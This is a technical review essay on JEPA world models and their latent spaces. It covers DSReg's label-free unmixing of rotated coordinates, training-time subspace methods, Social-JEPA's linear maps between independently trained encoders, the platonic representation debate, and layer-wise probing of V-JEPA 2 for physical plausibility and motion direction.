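Under the LeJEPA theorem, the latent state is Qz, where z lists the world variables and Q is an unknown rotation. A typical rotation mixes all the variables. *DSReg*, by Yujia Zheng, David Klindt, Randall Balestriero and Bernhard Schölkopf (October 2026), measures this mixing with a one-to-one matching score like A-JEPA's, but uses ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations. For a random rotation of d variables, the score is roughly √(2 ln d / d) when d is large. For LeWorldModel's 192 latent coordinates, the formula gives 0.23, which means each coordinate would share only about 5 per cent of its variance with its best match.

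The DSReg method looks for a further rotation that undoes Q, and it does so without labels.

### Why the distribution gives no clue

SIGReg cannot detect a rotation of isotropic Gaussian latent states, and neither can any other score that depends only on their distribution. The density at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation preserves. A sparse autoencoder trained only on these states cannot detect the rotation either.

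Independent component analysis, a standard way to unmix signals without labels, usually looks for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian, but here every direction is equally Gaussian. In a synthetic test by Zheng and colleagues, the matching score was 0.65 for the unprocessed latent state, 0.64 with FastICA (a common version of independent component analysis), 0.62 with principal component analysis, and 0.90 with DSReg.

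Watching the states over time does not help either if all variables change at the same speed, as the LeJEPA theorem assumes, because a rotation then also preserves the distribution of consecutive pairs. Unequal speeds would change this. If variable i has correlation ρᵢ between frames, the matrix of correlations between consecutive latent states is

Q diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) Qᵀ

and its eigenvectors are the columns of Q. When all the ρᵢ differ, ordinary linear algebra can recover the variables up to order and sign from the latent states alone. The paper's claim that "no distributional criterion can ever do better" therefore depends on equal speeds. With many variables the speeds would be hard to tell apart, though, since LeJEPA is only sure to keep every variable if the fastest changes less than twice as fast as the slowest.

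### Footprints in the observations

DSReg uses information in the observations to separate the world variables. Let x be a list of observed variables, such as pixel values. The Jacobian ∂x/∂z has one row per observed variable and one column per world variable. Each entry is the rate at which that observed variable changes when that world variable changes slightly. The footprint of a world variable is the set of observed variables that it affects in at least some situations (formally, those whose derivative with respect to it is nonzero with positive probability).

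Take the cup and knife positions c and k, with the rotated coordinates u = (c + k)/√2 and v = (c − k)/√2. Suppose there are three observed variables:

| Observed variable | ∂/∂c | ∂/∂k | ∂/∂u | ∂/∂v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = c | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x₂ = c + sin k | 1 | cos k | 0.71(1 + cos k) | 0.71(1 − cos k) |
| x₃ = k | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The cup's footprint is {x₁, x₂} and the knife's is {x₂, x₃}. The Jacobian for c and k has four nonzero entries, and after the 45-degree rotation all six entries are nonzero. Someone who knew only u and v could try every rotation, count the nonzero entries each time, and keep the rotation with the fewest.

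This search needs two conditions. One of them, Structural Diversity, requires that no two world variables have the same footprint. If the cup and the knife affected exactly the same observed variables, mixing them would fill in no zeros. Footprints may still overlap, differ in a single observed variable, or be nested one inside another. Some earlier theories excluded nested footprints, which occur with variables such as room lighting, because the lighting affects every pixel that the cup affects and many more.

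The other condition, no-cancellation, prevents a rotation from creating new zeros. Suppose the three observed variables were c + k, c − k and c. The footprints still differ, because the knife does not affect the third variable. But the Jacobian for c and k has five nonzero entries, while the one for u and v has four, since c + k depends only on u and c − k only on v. The search would therefore select the mixed coordinates. The condition rules this out by requiring that, for each observed variable, no fixed weighted sum of its nonzero derivatives is zero everywhere. In the table, x₂ meets it because its derivatives are 1 and cos k, and no fixed weights make those cancel for every k. The condition fails if an observed variable is a purely linear function of several world variables. In tests that blended linear and nonlinear observations, a nonlinear share of about 10 per cent was enough to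 raise the matching score to 0.9.

The theorem starts from a latent state Qz. Under the two conditions, every rotation R that minimises the number of nonzero entries in the Jacobian gives coordinates RQz that equal the world variables up to order and sign. Researchers still need labels to learn which coordinate describes the cup and whether positive means left or right.

The proof relies on the fact that, without cancellation, the footprint of a mixed coordinate is the union of the footprints of the variables in it. Because a rotation is invertible, each coordinate can be assigned a different world variable that it contains. Each union is at least as large as the assigned variable's footprint, so mixing never lowers the total count. The total stays the same only if every union is no larger than the assigned variable's footprint. In that case, the coordinate assigned to the mixed variable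 with the smallest footprint would also contain another variable. The other variable's footprint would have to fit inside the smallest one and therefore equal it, which Structural Diversity rules out.

### Estimating the Jacobian without a decoder

In practice nobody knows the Jacobian, so DSReg estimates it from stored images and their latent states. It first freezes the encoder and rescales its output to have unit variance in every direction. It then samples latent states as anchors and finds each anchor's nearest neighbours in the latent space. For each anchor, a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) predicts the differences between the anchor's observation and its neighbours' observations from the differences between their latent states. The fitted weights estimate the Jacobian around that anchor. The number of neighbours must exceed the number of latent dimensions,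 and the recommended ratio is 1.5, or 288 neighbours for a 192-dimensional state.

These regressions are, in a sense, small local decoders, since they predict observations from latent states. DSReg avoids reconstruction only in that it trains no decoder network and never changes the encoder to make images easier to reconstruct.

Estimated entries are never exactly zero, so DSReg minimises the sum of their absolute values instead of counting the nonzero ones. This usually favours sparse tables. For example, rotating the row (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its sum from 1 to 1.41. But the sum also depends on the size of the entries. In the cup-and-knife table, the row for x₂ has a smaller average sum in the mixed coordinates u and v (1.41) than in c and k (about 1.69), although the total over all three rows is still smaller for c and k (about 3.7) than for u and v (about 4.2). In some synthetic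 worlds, minimising the sum does select a slightly mixed rotation, which is why DSReg scored 0.90 instead of 1 in the comparison with FastICA, even though it had the exact Jacobian there. Most of this error disappeared when Zheng and colleagues refined such solutions using a count of entries above a threshold.

### Tests on synthetic worlds, simulators and images

With exact Jacobians and 8 to 128 variables, recovery was nearly perfect whenever the footprints differed, even by a single observed variable. When two variables had identical footprints, DSReg still found the plane containing both but could not separate them within it. With estimated Jacobians, the score fell slowly as the number of variables grew, from 0.85 at 128 to 0.82 at 2,048.

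The world-model probes used three simulated tasks: TwoRoom (navigation), PushT (pushing a block) and FetchSlide (sliding a puck with a robot arm). The researchers applied a random rotation to the simulator's true state, rather than using a trained encoder's output, and fitted DSReg with the rendered images as observations. The probes therefore test whether DSReg can undo a rotation, but not whether a trained world model's latent state differs from the true state only by a rotation.

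The control test used a linear model of the dynamics, fitted to 64 recorded transitions, in which each coordinate's change could depend on only two inputs. A planner used this model to choose among eight-step action sequences. DSReg reduced the error from 0.81 to 0.58 in TwoRoom, from 1.45 to 1.10 in PushT and from 1.24 to 0.85 in FetchSlide. The two-input limit explains much of the gain, because each physical variable depends on few others, but after a rotation each coordinate depends on all the others and a two-input model is bound to be wrong. Image retrieval that used the whole state was equally good before and after DSReg.

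In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues trained encoders from pixels, using small convolutional networks and LeJEPA's objective. They used two sets of rendered scenes with eight variables each, and 3DShapes, a public collection of rendered rooms with six variables such as wall colour and object size.

| Images | Linear readout of the full state (R²) | Matching score before DSReg | Matching score after | One-coordinate readout before (R²) | One-coordinate readout after (R²) |
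|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight coloured parts | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 | −0.08 | 0.88 |
| Eight moving objects | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 | −0.14 | 0.90 |
| 3DShapes | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 | not given | not given |

The full-state readout is the same before and after. On the two eight-variable sets, DSReg did about as well as the best rotation the researchers could fit with labels.

The one-coordinate readout uses a few labelled images to pick a single coordinate and fit a scale and an offset. It cannot combine coordinates, so it is unlikely to work on a rotated state. A linear probe with enough labels works equally well whether or not the state is rotated, so DSReg is most useful to someone who has few labels or wants to act on one variable at a time. Control improved less with these encoders than one might expect from the matching scores, with the two-input planner's error falling from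 0.63 to 0.52.

DSReg cannot make up for a poor encoder. On dSprites, a set of images of a single white shape, the full linear readout explained only about 53 per cent of the variance, and DSReg's matching score was about 0.60. An older sparsity criterion, applied to the same estimated Jacobians, scored 0.57, a difference within the noise. On 3DShapes, the older criterion scored 0.76 and DSReg scored 0.92.

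DSReg only rotates a finished latent space, so it does not worsen prediction or distance-based planning. It requires extra computation and stored observations.

### Two objects that roam the whole frame

Structural Diversity is doubtful for raw pixels because a variable's footprint includes every pixel it ever affects. If a cup and a knife can each be anywhere in the frame, the position of each affects every pixel at some time. The two positions then have identical footprints, so the theorem does not apply. The horizontal and vertical positions of a single cup have the same problem.

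*DSReg* calls the condition mild and suggests that the real world might not produce identical footprints, but a fixed camera above a table could easily produce them. In the paper's own benchmark of moving objects, each object stays in its own lane, which guarantees different footprints. The fitting step averages over blocks of pixels, but this does not separate two objects that pass through the same blocks. On dSprites, all the variables belong to one shape and change largely the same pixels. The paper attributes the low score there to the encoder, but overlapping footprints may also have contributed.

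The estimator could still work where the theorem does not apply, because it uses one neighbourhood of states at a time. In a frame with the cup on the left and the knife on the right, each pixel depends on at most one of them, so the local Jacobian contains many zeros, and mixing the two positions would make those entries nonzero. The sum of absolute values, averaged over frames, should therefore still favour separate coordinates if the objects stay roughly in place among the neighbours of each anchor. The PushT result is consistent with this, since the pusher and the block share one table and DSReg still reduced the error. However, this is not a proof, and neighbourhoods in a space of hundreds of dimensions may be too wide for the objects to stay roughly in place.

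The two position coordinates of one object are harder to separate, even locally. For a round cup seen from above, the edge runs equally in all directions, so the sum of absolute values is the same for every choice of perpendicular axes. For a square box, the sum would be smallest for axes parallel to its sides. An engineer may not mind this ambiguity, because any two perpendicular axes describe where the cup is without mixing in the knife's position.

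All of DSReg's benchmarks are simulated or rendered, and the researchers have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

### Giving directions a role during training

DSReg identifies meaningful axes in a trained model. A developer can instead choose in advance what some coordinates should represent and add a loss that trains the model to encode that information in them.

*SplitJEPA* does this with pairs of observations that share some variables. For example, two recordings of a robot pushing a cube might have the same task state but different lighting and camera angles. The model has one block of coordinates for what stays the same and another for what varies, and an added loss penalises any difference between the two recordings in the first block. Under the LeJEPA guarantee, the first block can depend on the varying variables only linearly, through some matrix A. If those variables differ by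 Δ between the recordings, the first block differs by AΔ. When the pairs together cover every direction of variation, AΔ can be zero for all of them only if A is zero. The two blocks are then separate, though the coordinates within each may still be rotated.

The coverage condition is easy to violate. If the lights dim by the same amount whenever the camera moves, some combination of lighting and camera angle never changes across the pairs, and the model cannot distinguish it from the task state. Imperfect training lets some variation leak into the first block, but only a limited amount. If the average squared difference in that block is ε and the varying variables have a mean squared change of at least μ in every direction, the size of A is at most √(ε/μ). SplitJEPA needs no labels for the variables, but someone has to know which recordings match and how many coordinates each block should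 have.

*Subspace-Decomposed JEPAs* (Thil, Read and colleagues, 2026) starts from LeWorldModel and reserves the first two, four or eight coordinates of the latent state for progress through a task. SIGReg acts only on the remaining "content" coordinates. On the progress coordinates, a triplet loss pulls a frame closer in angle to one from about the same time in the same recording, and pushes it away from one that is far away in time or from another recording. Both losses still change the shared encoder.

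The planning results, in per cent of successful attempts, are close to LeWorldModel's:

| Task | LeWorldModel, published | Two progress coordinates | Best number for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| Reacher | 86 | 84 | 88 |
| Push-T | 96 | 94 | 97.3 |
| OGBench-Cube | 74 | 72 | 72 |

The paper reports an improvement on three of the four tasks, but only when the number of progress coordinates is chosen separately for each task. With two progress coordinates on every task, the model improves on one and does worse on three. The differences are also small compared with the noise. One configuration with the same seed scored 100 on Push-T after training on one type of graphics card and 94 after training on another. The comparison on Reacher may understate the benefit, since LeWorldModel scored only 76 when Thil and colleagues reran it. Reserving a few coordinates for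 progress seems to do little harm to planning, but there is no firm evidence that it helps. Planning on two progress coordinates alone succeeded in only 28 per cent of Push-T attempts, so the content coordinates still contain most of the information needed for planning. Adding a loss that straightened the latent trajectories lowered the score by about 14 points.

It is not entirely clear whether the reserved coordinates represent "progress", despite their name. A linear probe on eight of them explained between 72 and 95 per cent of the variance in distance to the target, depending on the task. But the researchers fitted a new probe for each episode and tested it on one omitted step at a time, with the neighbouring steps still in the training data. When they fitted one probe to many episodes of the cube task, its R² was 0.03, compared with 0.11 for a probe given only the elapsed time, so no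 single readout of progress works across episodes. In the two-coordinate Push-T model, the angle formed by the progress coordinates mostly tracked elapsed time, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. On the cube task, with eight coordinates, it tracked the block's distance to its target (0.59) more closely than elapsed time (0.47).

Thil and colleagues also propose using sudden changes in this angle to detect when the task enters a new phase. The angle scored 0.41 at detecting, to within one step, when a gripper touched or released a cube, while the ordinary prediction error scored 0.24. Guessing scores 0.5, so neither was a useful detector at that precision.

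In *Orthogonal JEPA*, Cui, Heng and Ouyang (2026) assign directions to separate predictors without specifying what the directions should mean. K learned matrices, B₁ to B_K, each extract d/K numbers from the target's d coordinates, and each group of numbers has its own predictor. One added loss pushes the matrices to be orthogonal to one another, and another keeps every extracted number varying across examples. If the matrices are exactly orthogonal, they together form a rotation, and adding up the predicted parts gives a complete latent state.

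This does not reduce accuracy in the reported comparisons with a standard JEPA, but most of the gains are small. In forecasting more than 1,000 kinds of clinical event, the average precision–recall score rose from 0.711 to 0.718. In molecular simulations of benzene, the position error after 100 steps fell from 0.0701 to 0.0699 ångström. Planning improved more, with the return rising from 4.9 to 45.1 on a simulated walker and from 18.1 to 30.6 on an inverted pendulum. Both models had negative returns on a third task. These planning tests used three seeds and gave the model the simulator's state instead of images.

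The orthogonality loss does little to make the parts interpretable. Each predictor sees the whole context, so if it is flexible enough, its best output is its part of the best prediction for the full state. The total squared error is then the same for every orthogonal choice of the matrices, including one that mixes the cup with the knife in every group. The loss that keeps the numbers varying, or limits on the predictors, might favour some choices, but neither is evidently connected to named variables. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition and proves that the parts together preserve all the information up to an orthogonal change of basis, but this doesn't determine what each part means either. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonal directions need not be independent or correspond to meaningful variables, and they have not yet tested their model on tasks with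 known causal factors.

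## Social-JEPA and whether separately trained models agree

Training the same JEPA twice will usually produce two different sets of axes. If the two latent spaces differ only by a rotation or another invertible linear map, a single matrix converts every latent state of the first model into the matching state of the second. No matrix can do this if each run encodes the world with its own nonlinear distortion. Researchers can therefore test for such distortions by looking for a matrix that works, without needing a list of the true world variables. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test in *Social-JEPA* in March 2026.

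### One matrix between two encoders

Social-JEPA trained pairs of encoders from scratch, each on its own view of the same environment. The encoders never shared weights, and no loss connected them. Each encoder represented an image as 384 numbers and learned with an I-JEPA-style loss and a running-average target.

After training, the researchers collected latent states z₁ and z₂ that showed the same thing from the two views. They fitted a 384×384 matrix W by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights, so that Wz₁ came as close as possible to z₂. They then scored W on pairs that they had left out of the fit:

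| Views | R² | Rank correlation of distances | Ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallNORB: toys photographed from 0° and 160° | 0.891 | 0.872 | 73% |
| nuScenes: a car's front and rear cameras | 0.852 | 0.821 | 66% |
| nuScenes: front and side cameras | 0.838 | 0.804 | 64% |
| ImageNet: two recipes for cropping and recolouring photographs | 0.873 | 0.846 | 69% |

Repeating the runs with other random seeds changed R² by less than 0.01.

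The car result is surprising, because a rear camera cannot see the vehicle ahead. The two encoders can agree only about things that both views reveal, such as the weather or the type of road, and these may account for most of the variance in the latent states. The test may also be too easy, because the protocol splits the nuScenes pairs by timestamp, so a test frame can come from the same drive as a training frame recorded moments earlier. Holding out whole drives would be a better test.

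A control experiment shows how much agreement is possible without recognisable objects. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the images, the share of common neighbours fell to 14 per cent, but R² fell only to 0.616. The paper calls this a collapse, which is true of the neighbours but not of R². An R² of 0.89 should therefore be compared with about 0.6, not zero. The 0.89 is also an average over the whole latent state, so a small object's position could lie entirely in the 11 per cent that W misses.

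### Agreement is not specific to JEPA

The researchers ran the same test on models trained with other objectives. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo v3 train a model to give two versions of the same image similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones.

| Training method | R² on smallNORB | R² on ImageNet |
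|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| MAE | 0.882 | 0.409 |
| SimCLR | 0.678 | 0.437 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.987 | 0.358 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.611 | not given |

JEPA has the highest score on ImageNet, but on smallNORB MoCo v3 clearly beats it and MAE almost equals it. The ImageNet scores are also hard to trust. JEPA scores 0.489 here and 0.873 in the earlier comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. DINO and iBOT have identical ImageNet scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

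Other work finds linear agreement outside JEPA. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found that a single orthogonal map aligned the image embeddings of independently trained image–text models. The same map, fitted only on images, also improved the alignment of their text embeddings. This is a stricter test than Zhang and colleagues', because an orthogonal map cannot stretch any direction to improve the fit.

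### Why the symmetry of the loss does not explain it

Zhang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the symmetry of the JEPA loss under invertible linear maps. This symmetry means that two linearly related solutions can be equally good, but it doesn't guarantee that two independent runs will reach linearly related solutions. The symmetry also holds for nonlinear maps, so it equally allows the runs to differ nonlinearly.

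The paper claims in its introduction that latent prediction forces models into one linear equivalence class, but says in an appendix that its arguments do not guarantee this. Another of its arguments is circular because it assumes that both latent states are linear functions of one shared state, plus noise.

The LeJEPA theorem would explain the agreement. If two runs learn different rotations of the world variables, Q₁z and Q₂z, then the map W from the first to the second is Q₂Q₁ᵀ, which is also a rotation. But the theorem does not apply here, because *Social-JEPA* does not use SIGReg and the images from one camera on a car do not determine the full state of the street.

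Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that all the best solutions of a much simpler model, an autoencoder with no nonlinear steps, are linearly related on a given dataset. Whether distances also match between solutions depends on the training procedure. Under idealised gradient descent, the random initial weights permanently affect how far each direction is stretched, even with more data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this effect and leaves only a rotation between runs. *Social-JEPA* used weight decay, and its smallNORB map was fairly close to a scaled rotation, stretching no direction more than 1.68 times as much as any other. This match with the theorem may be a coincidence, since several of Shi and colleagues' predictions failed on trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions. For real JEPAs, the linear relationship has been found in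 experiments but not yet proved.

### Moving a probe from one model to another

If W translates latent states, it also translates probes. Suppose a probe with weights a₁ reads the cup's position from the first model as a₁ᵀz₁. Since z₁ = W⁻¹z₂, the same reading from the second model is a₁ᵀW⁻¹z₂, so the new weights are

a₂ = W^(−T) a₁

where W^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of W. A direction for editing the state follows a different rule, because adding v to z₁ adds Wv to z₂. The two rules explain the earlier example of a model that stores the cup and knife positions as c + k and k, where the cup's probe is (1, −1) but the edit that moves only the cup is (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same distinction for language models, and includes an orthogonal map as a control because the two rules then give the same vector.

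The evidence that this works for JEPA is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the translated probe classified 51.70 per cent of examples correctly in the second model, only about two points more than the untranslated probe's 49.59 per cent. The paper does not give the number of classes. If there were two, both scores are close to guessing. If there were many, the untranslated probe already worked well, which is odd for two unrelated sets of axes. Probes fitted directly to a model reached about 86 per cent in the paper's other downstream tests. If the task was the same, the translated probe lost most of the useful information.

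Transfer can fail for three reasons, according to the paper:

- W is ill-conditioned, meaning that it nearly flattens some directions, so its inverse greatly magnifies errors along them.
- W fits the training pairs but does not generalise to new ones.
- The task depends on a feature that the linear map does not preserve.

Mismatched pairs can cause the first problem. With 10 per cent of the pairs mismatched, R² fell from 0.891 to 0.814, and the ratio between W's largest and smallest stretch rose from 1.68 to about 14. With 30 per cent mismatched, R² was 0.692 and the ratio was 138. Differences in model size also reduce agreement. The small encoder's R² was 0.814 with a medium encoder and 0.742 with a large one.

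### The cost in pairs, and retraining

Fitting W requires paired recordings but no labels. Each of the 384 output coordinates has 384 weights, so without the penalty, at least 384 pairs are needed to determine the map. Noisy data requires many more. The matrix is small, with about 147,000 numbers (0.6 megabytes).

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) transferred a sentiment probe from the smallest of three Pythia language models to the two larger ones, using 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The transferred probes reached 98.5 and 98.9 per cent of the AUROC of probes trained on the target models. AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Guessing would therefore reach more than half of the target probes' AUROC, so the percentages slightly overstate how well the method works. Sentiment is also an easy case. In *Transferring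 Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved between Pythia models worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on code and on identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features restored their performance, so the transfer had preserved the features, but the original probe weights no longer fitted them.

Collecting pairs from two robots with different cameras is laborious, because someone has to synchronise the recordings. When a developer retrains a model for the same camera, pairs are easy to get because both versions can process the same stored images. The developer could then use one matrix, W, to transfer every existing probe to the new model. Each probe should transfer as well as W fits its feature, so the developer still needs a few labelled examples to check each important probe. *Social-JEPA* does not test this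 case directly, because its two encoders always learned from different views.

A model fine-tuned from existing weights may not need a matrix. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base language models and applied them unchanged to successors fine-tuned from the same weights. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. The probes' faults also carried over. On a second test set, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

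How well a probe works after further training also depends on which position it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant). Probes that read the positions of the text itself transferred with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes often decoded authorship less well after post-training. None of these results covers a model retrained from new random weights, and there is no reason to expect its axes to match the old ones.

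### The platonic representation hypothesis

*Social-JEPA* fits into a wider debate about whether all capable models converge on one representation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they measured the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

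The overlap was small, though, and it shrinks with more data. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured an overlap of 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs and 0.008 on 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues object that an image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the test becomes stricter as the data grows. This can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way.

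Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, questioned the trend with model size. Wide models can look similar by chance, and deep models have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which image and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After this correction, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured with linear CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances. Larger video encoders showed the same pattern.

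*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement also extends to global structure. The study connected all the samples in each model with the shortest possible network of links and found that more capable models shared more links. Requiring the links to have similar lengths weakened the trend. However, Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88 per cent of the shared links join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so this finding mostly repeats the local result.

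Shi and colleagues also found that the baseline correction can erase a real trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its sign, so global convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus on what the models would be converging to.

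These criticisms mostly don't apply to *Social-JEPA*. The disputed measures compare two models directly, while *Social-JEPA* first fits W and then measures the remaining difference. Two models can pass this test even if the distances between their representations differ, because W may stretch some directions. *Social-JEPA* also compares vision models with each other, and Koepke and colleagues found strong agreement in such comparisons.

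### Shared coordinates that people may not share

Two models can agree perfectly and still be hard to interpret. Suppose both encode the cup position c and the knife position k as the coordinates c and k + c³. The matrix W that maps one model's coordinates to the other's is then the identity, but a linear probe for the knife's position can still miss most of its variance. Encoders with the same architecture and similar data could easily share a nonlinear distortion like this. They could also share a direction that nobody has interpreted, and W would map it between the models without showing what it represents.

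Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that vision models share structure that language models lack. On ImageNet, two vision models from different families ordered the distances between images similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.82. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that among vision models. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions was not the only cause of the gap. Language models are an imperfect substitute for people, however, so comparisons with human judgments require data from humans.

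*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that convergence does not settle what a representation is about. Models might converge because they all rely on the same accidental correlation. For example, if two driving encoders share a direction along which activation rises at dusk, it could track darkness, headlights or heavier traffic. Translating the direction from one encoder to the other would not show which, but testing it on footage of an empty road at dusk could.

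## How V-JEPA 2 represents motion and physical plausibility

To find out what an encoder represents, researchers need videos whose physical facts they control. The most detailed study of this kind examines V-JEPA 2. The LeJEPA theorem does not cover this model's latent space because the model has no Gaussian constraint. The study is an attempt to explain behaviour that first appeared in the earlier model V-JEPA.

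### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025), an adult hides a glass of water behind a board, then moves the board towards the glass. If the board keeps going as though nothing were there, many six-month-olds are surprised.

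Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They showed it pairs of videos that differed in a single event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen comes out again. V-JEPA's predictor, without further training, predicted the next latent states, and the researchers measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual states. In these tests, V-JEPA was sensitive to object permanence and shape consistency, more so than pixel-prediction models and multimodal language models.

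The test shows that V-JEPA's predictions depend on something about the hidden ball. But it gives one number per video, and many different internal representations could produce the same number.

### The jump a third of the way through the encoder

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined the encoder of V-JEPA 2 layer by layer. The encoder is a transformer that cuts a 16-frame clip into 1,568 blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and represents each block as a vector. The vectors pass through 24 layers in the Large version and 40 in the Giant version. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between blocks.

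At each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors of all blocks and fitted a linear probe to separate possible from impossible videos in IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes. In the impossible videos an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path. Each impossible video differs from its matching possible video only at a single break point, so texture and colour don't distinguish the two.

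In the early layers the probes were correct about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the encoder, accuracy rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. The rise came at the same relative depth in the Large, Huge and Giant versions and for all three kinds of violation. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output.

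*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that the part of IntPhys with both kinds of label has only 180 possible and 180 impossible videos. A probe with 1,024 weights can perfectly fit any set of labels for that many videos, so only its scores on held-out videos are informative. The study reports those scores.

The jump does not seem to be a general effect of depth, because it appeared in a probe for detecting shuffled frames but not in probes for counting objects, classifying photographs or recognising everyday actions. When the researchers trained a new predictor on each layer of the Large encoder and repeated the surprise test, the middle layers gave the best results. The first layer also did well, presumably because the new predictor could compute what the encoder had not yet computed.

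### Speed early, direction later

To test whether V-JEPA 2 represents motion as well as the plausibility of a whole video, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 videos of a ball rolling across a frictionless floor, seen from above. The videos covered eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. Another 280 videos showed a ball accelerating from rest. Probes could decode speed and the size of the acceleration from the first layers onwards. They could decode direction, which they predicted as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), reliably only in the Physics Emergence Zone.

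V-JEPA 2's early layers have access to speed because each input block spans two frames, while a model that encodes single frames does not. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) illustrates this with two scenes in which every object is in the same place but moves in the opposite direction. The current frames are identical pixel for pixel, so a single-frame encoder must give them the same latent state. LeWorldModel encodes frames one at a time, so no probe on a single latent state could tell these scenes apart.

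Joseph and colleagues also report that V-JEPA 2 represents acceleration without first computing velocity. Their videos can't show this, because every accelerating ball starts from rest and rolls for the same two-thirds of a second. Its average speed is therefore exactly proportional to its acceleration, so a probe could predict acceleration perfectly from average speed alone.

The evidence is better that the model stores speed and direction rather than the horizontal and vertical components of velocity. With the speeds in this dataset, a linear readout from the two components alone can reach an R² of at most 0.8 for direction. The measured R² was 0.97, so the latent state contains something closer to direction itself.

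As the ball's direction becomes easier to read, the way the model stores it also changes. In the early layers, information about direction is tied to particular places in the image, and no single block has enough to determine the direction. Between layers 7 and 8 of the Large model, individual blocks start to have enough, even those far from the ball, and a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half. The model seems to copy the ball's direction across the whole image rather than keeping it in a slot for the ball.

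The researchers also tested direction probes for individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of videos with many moving objects. Probe performance rose at the same depth in the model as it had for a lone ball, but direction was much harder to decode, with an R² no higher than about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for the lone ball.

### A ring of tuned units

At the end of the Physics Emergence Zone, most of the units that the researchers examined inside the layers respond to the direction of the ball's motion. Each of these units is most active for one direction, and its activity falls smoothly as the ball's path turns away from that direction. Together, the units' preferred directions cover the full circle. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of primates. The model has no such arrangement for direction in layer 0, and none for speed in any layer.

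A ring of many units sounds like a complicated code, but it need not be. If a unit with preferred direction φ has activity cos(θ − φ), then

cos(θ − φ) = cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ

which is a weighted sum of the same two numbers for every unit. A thousand such units hold no more than cos θ and sin θ, and a linear probe recovers both. The ring is therefore private only in the mildest sense, like a rotated set of axes.

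### Does direction take 40 dimensions?

Joseph and colleagues nevertheless conclude that V-JEPA 2 represents motion direction in many dimensions. They trained a probe to read motion direction from the latent states, removed the feature it used, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until the probes failed. They had to remove about 40 to 50 features in the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for plausibility. They contrast this with a physics engine, which would store direction in one or two reusable variables.

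However, the procedure doesn't measure the number of variables. The earlier model stores the positions of a cup and a knife, c and k, as c + k and k, so the cup's probe is (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves c + 2k. If the two positions are independent and equally variable, a second probe on c + 2k still explains a fifth of the variance of c. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the procedure would give two dimensions for the cup's position, which is a single variable.

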